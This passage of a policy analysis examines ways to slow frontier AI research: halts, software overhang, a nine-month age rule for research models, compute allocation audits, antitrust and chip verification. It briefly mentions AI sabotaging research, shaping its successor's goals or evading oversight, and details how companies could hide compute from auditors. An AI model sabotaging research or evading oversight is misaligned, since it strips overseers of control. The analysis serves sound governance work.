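Researchers find better methods through small experiments, each of which falls far below any plausible limit on a single run. During a halt, a company can also write, buy or generate training material, including the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and use it when training resumes. Waiting can even save money. ChinaTalk notes that sellers often offer high-quality datasets and training tasks far more cheaply some months after the leading companies first buy them.

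A company can also train its existing models further. A cap on new large training runs would have allowed the training behind OpenAI's o1, for example. Distilling a model into a smaller one lets the same chips run many more AI research assistants, and the company can keep both models internal.

Staff could also use a rival's newest model through an ordinary subscription. A limit on the company's own models or chips doesn't cover this, because the rival supplies both. This gap matters most when only some companies have agreed to slow down.

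| Work | Ban on releases | Ban on large runs | Nine-month age rule for research models | Cap on all research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research with unreleased models | Free | Free once the model exists | Limited | Limited |
| Small experiments | Free | Free | Slower, with older assistants | Limited |
| Preparing data and tasks | Free | Free | Slower, with older assistants | Limited if machines generate them |
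| Further training of existing models | Free | Free below the size limit | Free | Limited |
| Distillation | Free | Usually free | Free, if the teacher is old enough | Limited |
| Research with a rival's model | Free | Free | Free unless the rule covers all models | Free unless the rule counts outside compute |

### The software overhang

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that a limit on training runs alone is weak because it creates a "software overhang". A capable model needs both compute and good methods. If a rule delays large runs, researchers still find better methods but cannot yet use them in a large model. When the regulator approves the next run, the company applies all the accumulated improvements at once and capability jumps. Before then, the unused methods can spread to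 other developers, or China could steal them.

An example shows how much continued progress inside a company can reduce the delay from a halt. Suppose large runs are halted for twelve months. The company's largest run before the halt used 5e26 operations, and it has the same chips before, during and after the halt. Its methods normally improve threefold a year, and its researchers can develop them with small experiments alone.

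If research continues at full speed during the halt, the first permitted run, in month 12, uses the same methods as a run started that month without the halt. Either run is equivalent to 1.5e27 operations with the methods of month 0. The company loses the models it would have trained during the year, so a capability level that needed a run in month 1 comes eleven months late, but models from month 12 onward arrive on time.

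Suppose the company also slows its research to half speed during the halt. Its methods improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and the first run afterwards is worth about 8.7e26. The company needs another six months at normal speed to make up the difference.

| | No halt | Halt, research at full speed | Halt, research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a run starting in month 12 | 1.5e27 | 1.5e27 | 8.7e26 |
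| Change since the last large run | Small, after many steps | 3x in one step | 1.7x in one step |
| First run worth 1.5e27 starts | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Lasting delay | None | None | 6 months |

In general, if a halt lasts *T* months and research runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, then

lasting delay = *T* × (1 − *s*).

The formula doesn't depend on how fast methods improve. Drafters can therefore agree that a twelve-month halt needs half-speed research to gain six lasting months, even if they disagree about whether efficiency rises 3x or 6x a year. The rate only determines the size of the jump when the halt ends. At 6x a year, full-speed research during the halt would produce a sixfold jump.

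The jump in capability after a halt also makes new dangers harder to catch early. When a company trains models regularly, testers see a series of slightly stronger models and can notice a new danger while it is still mild. If training stops but research continues at full speed, the next model they test will be three generations ahead of the last one they studied, and the company will probably be in a hurry to use it.

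### How far methods can improve without large runs

The most disputable assumption in the example is that small experiments are enough. For some improvements, they plainly are. If engineers find a faster way to do a mathematically identical calculation, the trained model would be the same, so they don't need to train one to check. They do need enough hardware to test whether the calculation is faster at scale. The company can also test better graders for reinforcement learning on models it already has.

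Other improvements show their value only in large runs. A laboratory limited to small runs would have underestimated the transformer, for example. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a company that resumes large runs would end up somewhere between catching up to where it would have been and merely continuing at the old rate. One reason is that a company's large run goes better if it did a somewhat smaller one the year before, because the staff have already met many of the failures that occur only at scale.

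The formula can account for this. If a quarter of normal progress in methods depends on large runs, halting those runs reduces *s* to 0.75 by itself, and a twelve-month halt gains three months. But the halt also frees the chips those runs would have used, and the company can raise *s* again by using them for experiments. Final training runs probably use only a small share of research compute, so this increase would be modest.

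In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a reason to expect more delay. In their model, spending on compute also drives progress in methods, so the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would also grow half as fast. They offer some experimental support, which they call limited.

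This is a good argument against treating software as something that improves by itself. It is a weaker defense of a ban on large training runs, because total compute could keep growing as before under such a ban, with experiments using all of it. The historical evidence can't settle the matter either, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so nobody has observed what happens to one when the other stops growing. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which counts somewhat against that assumption. This evidence isn't decisive, since METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

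A halt on large runs probably causes some lasting delay, but much less than the length of the halt. Pacing proposals from late 2026 therefore mostly limit research as a whole. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a cap on individual runs only as a backstop. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit capabilities research to about 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay to an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

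Supporters of slowing research sometimes overlook that it can lead to faster progress later. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that reducing one overhang enlarges another. If methods improve slowly while factories keep producing chips, the company will have more chips when the limit ends, and progress could then be very fast. The AI Futures Project accepts this for long international agreements, under which unused compute could build up for years, but worries about it less for a domestic limit that lasts a year or so.

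A more drastic answer is to ensure that the chips can't be used for training. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce only chips that run approved ones. Countries would phase out the older chips so that no large stock remained for a renewed race. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training efficiency improves. Even this plan is vulnerable to better methods, because they let a smaller number of leftover chips do more.

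### Release delays and the gap with China

All of this research can continue during a release delay, so ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis does not count such a delay as pacing. Release delays are still worth studying because ChinaTalk thinks US regulation is moving toward them, and because they affect Chinese companies in a way many people don't expect.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. It dates models by their public release, but US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's figure to estimate the US lead.

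Chinese companies would probably be further behind without US models to learn from. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by historical trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It said Chinese companies had closed half of that gap, about 6.5 months, by distilling US models. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because Chinese companies also pick up research ideas, buy training data after its price has fallen, and may steal secrets. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save effort.

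A six-month release delay would take away about as much as distillation provides, so ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably stay about the same and might widen. Limits on compute or research methods, however, would shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project is similarly unworried about the short term, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted completely.

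Comparing public releases would at first give a misleading picture of the gap between US and Chinese models. On ChinaTalk's figures, the best US internal model is nine months ahead of the best Chinese model and two months ahead of the best public US model. If US releases were delayed by another six months, China would appear to trail by one month instead of seven, although nothing had changed inside any company. Politicians could easily take this as proof that the delay had given China the lead.

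The six months of lost learning could also be an overestimate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. If those defences hold, Chinese companies have already lost much of what a release delay would take away. ChinaTalk doubts they will hold for programming, since customers need to see the code and actions a model produces even when its reasoning stays hidden. A release delay also doesn't stop theft or gossip, and a stolen copy of an unreleased model would be worth more the longer the delay lasted.

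An agreement should specify whether it is meant to delay public access or development, because a release delay can hold back public access without slowing development.

### Keeping new models out of research for nine months

Unlike a ban on large runs, the AI Futures Project's age rule lets a company train any model it likes, but the company can't use the model to conduct or assist AI research until nine months after training ended. Under this rule, Anthropic could not use a model that finished training in mid-July 2026 for AI research before mid-April 2027.

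The group sees three advantages in the rule. It would delay any danger of AI sabotaging research or shaping its successor's goals. Companies would probably sell a model to the public before using it on their own research, so society would encounter new abilities earlier than it does now. The rule would also be a small burden if AI research assistants turn out not to matter much, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept it.

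The same property limits how much the rule can slow research today. If METR's central estimates are right, AI accounts for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace to 1.9 times the old rate. Removing all AI assistance would then reduce the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. A nine-month lag would reduce it less, because the models of early 2026 were already helpful. The rule would slow research more if newer models took over a larger share of the work.

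The date when training ended tells an auditor which models are allowed. Finding out which models staff actually used is much harder. Lifland lists what someone would have to verify:

- No internal job runs a model that is too new.
- The company has correctly separated internal work from work for customers, since customers may use the new model.
- Nobody uses the public version of the new model for AI research and then brings the results back into the company.
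- Staff don't use another company's new model for the same purpose.
- The auditors know about all the compute, so that forbidden work can't happen on chips they never see.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. Fixing a bug in the training software counts, while fixing one in the payroll system presumably doesn't, and the same assistant may do both in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with some practice. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Dropping them would hinder safety research and monitoring, because the newest model is the one safety researchers most need to study and is sometimes the best tool for monitoring other models.

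"Finished training" needs a definition too, because companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can start using one before training ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a solution for a shorter waiting period. The developer sends an auditor a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the checkpoint. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. Each checkpoint has its own waiting period, so further training produces a new hash and starts a new wait.

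The proposal lets developers continue training a checkpoint during its wait. annawang rejected a ban on this training, partly because a ban would create the overhang Lifland describes and partly because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one incident, such as a corrected model needed to counter a harmful one. These details would also apply to a nine-month rule, though the emergency exception would matter more because the ordinary wait is so long.

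An age rule and a cap on research compute complement each other fairly well. The age rule has little effect on human researchers with plenty of chips, and the cap doesn't stop a very strong model from making good use of the few chips that remain.

### What companies must disclose about internal use

The law does not require companies to report most of the facts an auditor needs for such a rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also explain how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

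Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. They cover risks, not the pace of development, so a company could file each one on time without mentioning when a model finished training or how much research it does.

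The EU AI Act is weaker on this point. Its preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether research that leads to a later product counts as "essential" to it.

Two bills in the US Congress would add to these duties. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which resembles California's SB 53 in several respects. Developers would have to publish how they use risk assessments when deciding on internal deployment, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days SB 53 normally allows. The AI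 Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about models that exist only inside a company, including a model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI development. That duty would help someone enforce a pause, but neither bill was law when Fist and colleagues wrote.

Fist and colleagues say that companies disclose the vast majority of information about automated research voluntarily or not at all. They would require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but let them decide what to publish about their progress in automating research. This would protect trade secrets, but the required disclosures would omit the information most useful for measuring the pace of progress.

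Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed more than the law requires, but not everything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment of research speed, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would help others go faster.

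He has a point, because unused methods can spread to companies outside a pause. But an age rule could start with much less sensitive information. For each checkpoint that staff use, the company could give an auditor the fingerprint of the weights, the date training ended and the date the checkpoint was first used in research. A rival who saw all three would learn something about the company's schedule but almost nothing about its methods.

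## Auditing how a company uses its compute

An auditor can use the fingerprints and dates of a company's models to work out which ones its staff may use for research. To find out what the company's chips were doing, the auditor also needs a record of their work. The most detailed proposal for such a record is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports what it used its compute for and an outside auditor checks the report.

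Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule needs something like VCAD, even if the rule never mentions compute, because a company can break almost any rule on chips that nobody is watching. Even when a rule only requires safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents, a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden machines. A regulator could do without the publication part of VCAD, though publication lets rivals and the public see whether a company is slowing down.

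### From the log to a published share

Under the procedure that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026, a company first builds a database with an entry for every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time window and who was responsible. The other details depend on the kind of job:

- For research, the entry includes the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job (if one did), and any further jobs it started.
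- For customer use, it includes the model, the number of tokens, the transcript where the company keeps one, and whether the material later went into training.
- For the company's own use of a model, it includes the same details and any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- For monitoring, it includes the work being monitored.

The links between jobs are important because an agent might spend one chip-hour writing code and then start an experiment that takes thousands.

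The company next converts its different chips to one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. This step is easy to manipulate. Suppose a company does all its research on new chips and everything else on H100s, and research actually uses 19% of its compute. If it rates the new chips 25% below their real speed, research will appear to use only 15%. No single conversion rate is exactly right, since a chip can be much better at serving customers than at training. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish the rates they use, so that outsiders can at least object to them.

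AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into categories. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Capabilities work includes experiments, data generation and filtering, training, and any internal use of models that supports these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held as spares or newly installed.

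Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the material later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards (classifiers that look for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
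| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They add the second row to capabilities research, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before and 20% after. A drafter setting a cap has to say whether it applies to the first row or to both.

The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as other research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to a channel with real liability, such as the company's financial reports. They expect liability to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

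### What the auditor has to establish

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks. One is to confirm that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company says. The other is to confirm that the company isn't using any compute that the auditor can't see.

For the visible compute, the auditor can draw entries from the log and check them against the code and data, and with the people responsible. The random sample of projects is a fairly strong check on research. If 10% of the compute in the "other research" category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. At 5%, the chance would be 79%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from a description the company wrote.

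That sample wouldn't catch research disguised as customer traffic, a larger category that is harder to inspect. Some business customers buy a service under which the company keeps no record of what they send or receive, so an auditor has no transcripts to read. The company could open such an account and run its own experiments through it. To check for this, the auditor could compare the chip-hours logged for each large account with what the customer paid, and ask some customers to confirm their usage. The company would need to explain any account that used a lot of compute and paid almost nothing.

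The first step in looking for hidden compute is to compare the chip-hours a company had available with the chip-hours its logged jobs used. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for in each two-week report. If the logged jobs add up to 31.2 million, the company has to show that the remaining 2.4 million, about 7%, were idle. Maintenance records would help show this.

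This arithmetic only covers chips on the auditor's list. A company could rent chips under another name or have a partner run its experiments, and Larsen and Dean consider outside compute one of the most worrying ways to cheat. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither. An auditor can't confirm that statement from company records alone, and would also need physical checks on chips and data centres.

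Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong motive to cheat. They believe auditors who took additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown.

An error of a given size matters more as the cap gets tighter. Suppose the company in the table reports using 19% of its compute for capabilities research and 51% for customers, but ten points of the customer share are really research. Its true research share is 29%, about one and a half times what it reported. A company whose compute grows 2.5x a year would take five and a half months to grow that much. Before the reallocation, when research took 64%, the same ten points would have added only 16% to research. If Larsen and Dean's 6% means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reported 19% could really be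 using 25%, nearly a third more.

Companies have a strong motive to misreport how they use their compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 10% of its compute would be worth roughly $4 billion a year.

### Work that fits more than one category

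Safety research is the hardest use of compute to classify. If researchers find a better way to make a model follow instructions, the model becomes both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work done solely to reduce risks to society. Larsen and Dean draw a similar line by counting all mixed work as capabilities research. They admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, but they think the exact wording doesn't matter much as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from compute outside that category.

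Customer traffic is also hard to classify, because a company may not know at the time whether it will later train on the data. A conversation might be ordinary customer service in March, but the company could add it, or a paraphrase of it, to a training set in September. An honest report filed in March would then be wrong. The rule could require the company to correct the old report, or to count the compute as research in the period when training begins. The second option is simpler and harder to exploit, since few people would read a correction to a six-month-old report. The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training on customer data would avoid the problem but deprive companies of a useful source of data.

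Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Their purpose is to improve the model, but they are technically inference because the model is only producing output. A company that reported "training" and "inference" separately could honestly put them under inference. Larsen and Dean list rollouts under internal inference and then classify them by purpose, so rollouts for a more capable model count as capabilities work. A drafter who wants to protect service to customers should therefore write "inference for outside customers" rather than just "inference".

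The log helps with internal coding agents, which switch between research and other work, because it links each agent to the research jobs it launched. It helps less when an agent only gives advice and a person starts the job. A cautious rule would count an agent's compute as capabilities research unless the company can show that it was used for something else.

### Making safety research public

The AI Futures Project proposes that a company could count work toward the minimum share of compute it must spend on safety only if it published the results and code. This would avoid most arguments over what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything, which is much easier than judging what the research was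 for.

Complete openness would make the research less useful, however. Safety researchers often need the company's best models and production code, and the company would withhold these from any project whose code it had to publish. The group would therefore approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask an auditor for more. The auditor would see the unredacted records and make sure that any progress in capabilities was still made public. The minimum would start at about 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise toward 25% if the system worked.

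| Remedy | What the auditor checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count all mixed work as capabilities research | Whether the work has any effect on capability | Discourages useful safety research under a tight cap |
| Publish code and results | Whether the company published everything | Leaks methods, or keeps safety work away from the best models |
| Estimate what the company could gain from its safety research | The likely value of each finding to its frontier models | Depends heavily on the auditor's judgement |
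| Donate the compute to outside safety groups | Whether the groups received it and used it themselves | Outsiders may lack access to the newest models |

Another drawback of publication during a pause is that developers who never agreed to slow down, including those in China, can use any capabilities progress that comes out of the safety research. Publication removes the company's private advantage but may speed up the field as a whole.

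A cap on capabilities research should probably count mixed work as capabilities research by default, because companies then gain little from relabelling. The cap should come with a separate minimum for safety research, or companies will cut the mixed projects first. Work that a company publishes could count toward the minimum.

### Caps, minimums and a growing fleet

A minimum share for safety doesn't slow capabilities research by itself. The company in the table could raise its other research from 4% to 11% by taking seven points from customers, and leave capabilities research at 64%. A minimum share for customers does restrict research, but how easily the company can meet it depends on demand. To raise that share from 19% to 51%, the company has to use nearly three times as much compute to serve customers, and it may have to lower its prices or leave chips idle.

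*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine where the compute for safety research should come from. In the model, a regulator tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the service that customers lose and the delay to each new capability. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking the safety compute from customers, with more taken early on, reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

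Gan's model is a serious challenge to research caps because it suggests that companies could get most of the safety benefit without slowing down. But this depends on how quickly extra compute produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. Larsen and Dean also want the delay to provide time for a more durable policy, which Gan leaves out. In the model, committing a fixed share of compute to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside unless that research also advances capability, which is a further reason to take classification seriously.

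A cap written as a share of compute weakens as a company buys chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 64 for capabilities research. A 19% cap reduces this to 19 units. If the company's fleet of chips grows 2.5x a year, research is back to 64 units after *t* years, where

19 × 2.5ᵗ = 64.

That gives *t* ≈ 1.33, or about 16 months. By then the company has 337 units in total and has never broken the cap.

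| Yearly growth of the fleet | Months to regain 64 units under a 19% cap | Under a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 16 | 19 |
| 3x | 13 | 16 |
| 4x | 10–11 | 13 |

The faster rates may be more realistic. According to Epoch AI, compute spending is growing about 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, although spending is not a direct measure of chip-hours.

The share cap still slows the company, since capabilities research would otherwise have reached 216 units by month 16. But a drafter who wants to hold research at its reduced level has to add an absolute cap. The rule could allow 19% of compute or 19 units, whichever is lower. After 16 months, the absolute cap would limit research to under 6% of the larger fleet.

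An absolute cap also removes the incentive to buy compute just to raise the research allowance. Under a 19% share cap, a company's allowance rises by 19 units for every 100 it buys, whatever it does with the rest. It could buy old chips cheaply, leave them idle and use the extra allowance on its best machines. A conglomerate such as Google, which rents computing to other businesses, could claim 19% of a far larger total unless the rule defines which compute counts. The rule should also apply to each reporting period, because a company with a 15% cap averaged over a year could devote 60% of its compute to research for three months and none for the other nine.

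### How much time a 15% cap might gain

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would cause a one-year delay, assuming the cap begins in January 2027, about six weeks after they published the proposal. That start date was optimistic, because no company had the auditing in place. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

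Such an estimate depends heavily on how AI progress responds to compute and on when the limit begins. The AI Futures Project modelled its own minimum shares in August, assuming that the limit would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering. Its estimate would change if the limit began earlier or if safety research added more capability than the group assumed.

A simple calculation suggests that a one-year delay is at least plausible. Suppose a company's fleet grows 4x a year and its methods improve 3x a year, so the effective compute behind its research grows 12x a year. Reducing the research share from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3. If methods keep improving at the old rate, this sets the company back about seven months. If they improve at half speed because researchers have less compute for experiments, the company takes about two years to reach the level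 of effective compute it would otherwise have reached in one.

The calculation leaves out any speed-up from AI that improves AI, and it assumes that everybody reports honestly. A company that held its reported share at 15% and hid another 10 percentage points would use 25%, and would lose much less time.

### Cost, secrecy and the choice of auditor

Companies can reasonably object that a full log of their compute use would be one of the most valuable documents they own, because a rival could learn from it which experiments they run, on what data and at what scale. The sensible arrangement is to publish only the broad shares of compute that go to each use, and to show the log only to the auditor. The shares are far less revealing, although rivals could still learn something about a company's strategy from the split between research and customers. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems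 could do some of the auditor's reading, since a company can erase their memory afterwards.

Auditors will probably still see less than they need. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have not entirely kept the promise, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. An auditor of compute would face the same resistance. VCAD therefore needs a rule for refusals, such as counting any job the auditor may not inspect as capabilities research.

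Logging probably costs little, since companies already have to schedule jobs and bill customers. The main sacrifice is the research a company gives up. It can sell the compute it frees, which offsets part of the loss, but it risks falling behind rivals who don't take part. ChinaTalk argues that the loss would be smaller than most people expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. That would help little if a single US company slowed down while its US competitors did not. Fist and colleagues say good policy should not systematically put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A purely voluntary cap does not meet that condition.

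The choice of auditor affects how far anyone can trust the result. The AI Futures Project considers several possibilities:

- A government could certify private auditors, as it recognises the bodies that accredit colleges or inspect ships.
- A government agency could do the work, although Congress might have to pass a law before it could compel audits.
- Competitors could send representatives, who would have the expertise and the motive to look hard, but would also see their rivals' secrets.
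- Employees could report violations, which the group thinks might be enough on its own if the penalties were harsh.

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset the company. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from the whole industry. A company could still bribe officials to ignore forbidden work. But the AI Futures Project thinks such corruption would be easier to catch under a compute rule than under a rule about risk, because a compute rule leaves less room for judgment.

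### The antitrust problem

A company can publish what share of its compute goes to each use, and hire an auditor, without anyone's permission. But if several companies agree to cap their research, they may break US competition law.

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those that simply restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks a court could see an agreement to pace AI development as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978, when a society of engineers claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the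 public.

Compute reallocation gives companies a somewhat better defence than a plain pause would. The company in the table would more than double its service to customers, which is hard to describe as restricting output. But it would also develop better products more slowly, and a court could regard that as the harm. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view companies more favourably if they invested jointly in safety research and each set their own development schedule. That agreement would carry less legal risk because it leaves out the cap.

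Existing antitrust exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly protect companies, so the firm considers government involvement, and possibly a new exemption, important. Amodei likewise said in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. A law that imposed the same cap on every frontier company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another. Until such a law passes, each company could announce its own cap and keep to it whatever its rivals did, but it would have to avoid discussing the number with them privately.

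### What companies disclose so far

As of December 2026, no company appears to have adopted VCAD. Anthropic has come closest with its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included compute allocation as one of three measurements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that between 13 and 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research compute and research done by AI used about 12%.

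These figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of its total compute Anthropic devotes to research. The 6% would be the same whether research used a fifth of the company's chips or two thirds. In Larsen and Dean's example, before reallocation, safety and other non-capabilities research also makes up about 6% of research compute, while capabilities research uses 64% of total compute.

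The figures also cover only one week, and Anthropic estimated them itself. It plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such measurements, and said it expects the numbers would change if companies coordinated on pacing. OpenAI has proposed a different measure. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It could help track progress, but it doesn't measure how OpenAI divides its compute.

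## Checking chips and data centres independently

VCAD starts from a company's own records, which a rival company or a foreign government may not trust. In that case, inspectors need evidence that the party being inspected doesn't control, such as factory output, power use or the result of rerunning a computation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

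- Did the declared work happen as the developer says?
- Do the resulting models, data and code meet the rule?
- Did the known data centres do any work that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a data centre that nobody declared?

The proposal has six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions on its own. Three layers use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips (network taps), and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies, and could start with little preparation. The hardware layers need much more research before they would hold up against a determined state. The scheme is meant only for work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

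In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides have inspected, where they could analyse confidential data without exposing it. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss. Still, anyone who wants a limit sooner needs to know what inspectors could do before the hardware and data centre are ready.

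| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggling, and what the chips do | Records exist; tracking every new chip is a proposal |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Small sites, and what happens inside large ones | In use |
| On-site inspection | The chips present, and whether they are switched on | Unknown sites, and most of what running chips compute | Established in other treaties; proposed for AI |
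| Power meters | Total energy use | How many operations the energy paid for | Tested on real chips by researchers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work that needs little traffic | Proposed |
| On-chip reporting | Which code and models a chip runs | Chips that lack the feature or have a compromised version | Basic security features are common; reporting that a rival could trust is not ready |
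| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Anything undeclared | Proposed, with open technical problems |
| Cloud providers' records | Each customer's chips, hours and bandwidth | Data centres that a developer or state runs itself | Providers collect most of the data; pooling it is a proposal |

### The size of a hidden run

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 5e26 operations. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4e14 operations a second, so the run needs

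5e26 / 4e14 = 1.25e12 chip-seconds.

The developer needs about 145,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The chips would draw about 145 MW at 1 kW each, or about 200 MW if servers, networking and cooling bring the total to 1.4 kW per chip. That is comparable to the output of a small power station.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider satellites reliable for finding data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them from other buildings. A developer could use a smaller site by training for longer, but this run would take about four years on 10,000 H100s, and the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished.

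This safety margin shrinks as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises 3x a year, a developer could reach the same result with about 22 MW after two years, and with less than 10 MW before the end of the third. At 6x a year, the power needed would fall below 10 MW in under two years.

Small experiments are hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 1e21 operations. Eight H100s could do that many operations in under four days, using about as much power as an electric shower. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers trying to advance the frontier are somewhat easier to detect, because they have to test some of their ideas at scale.

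### Finding the chips

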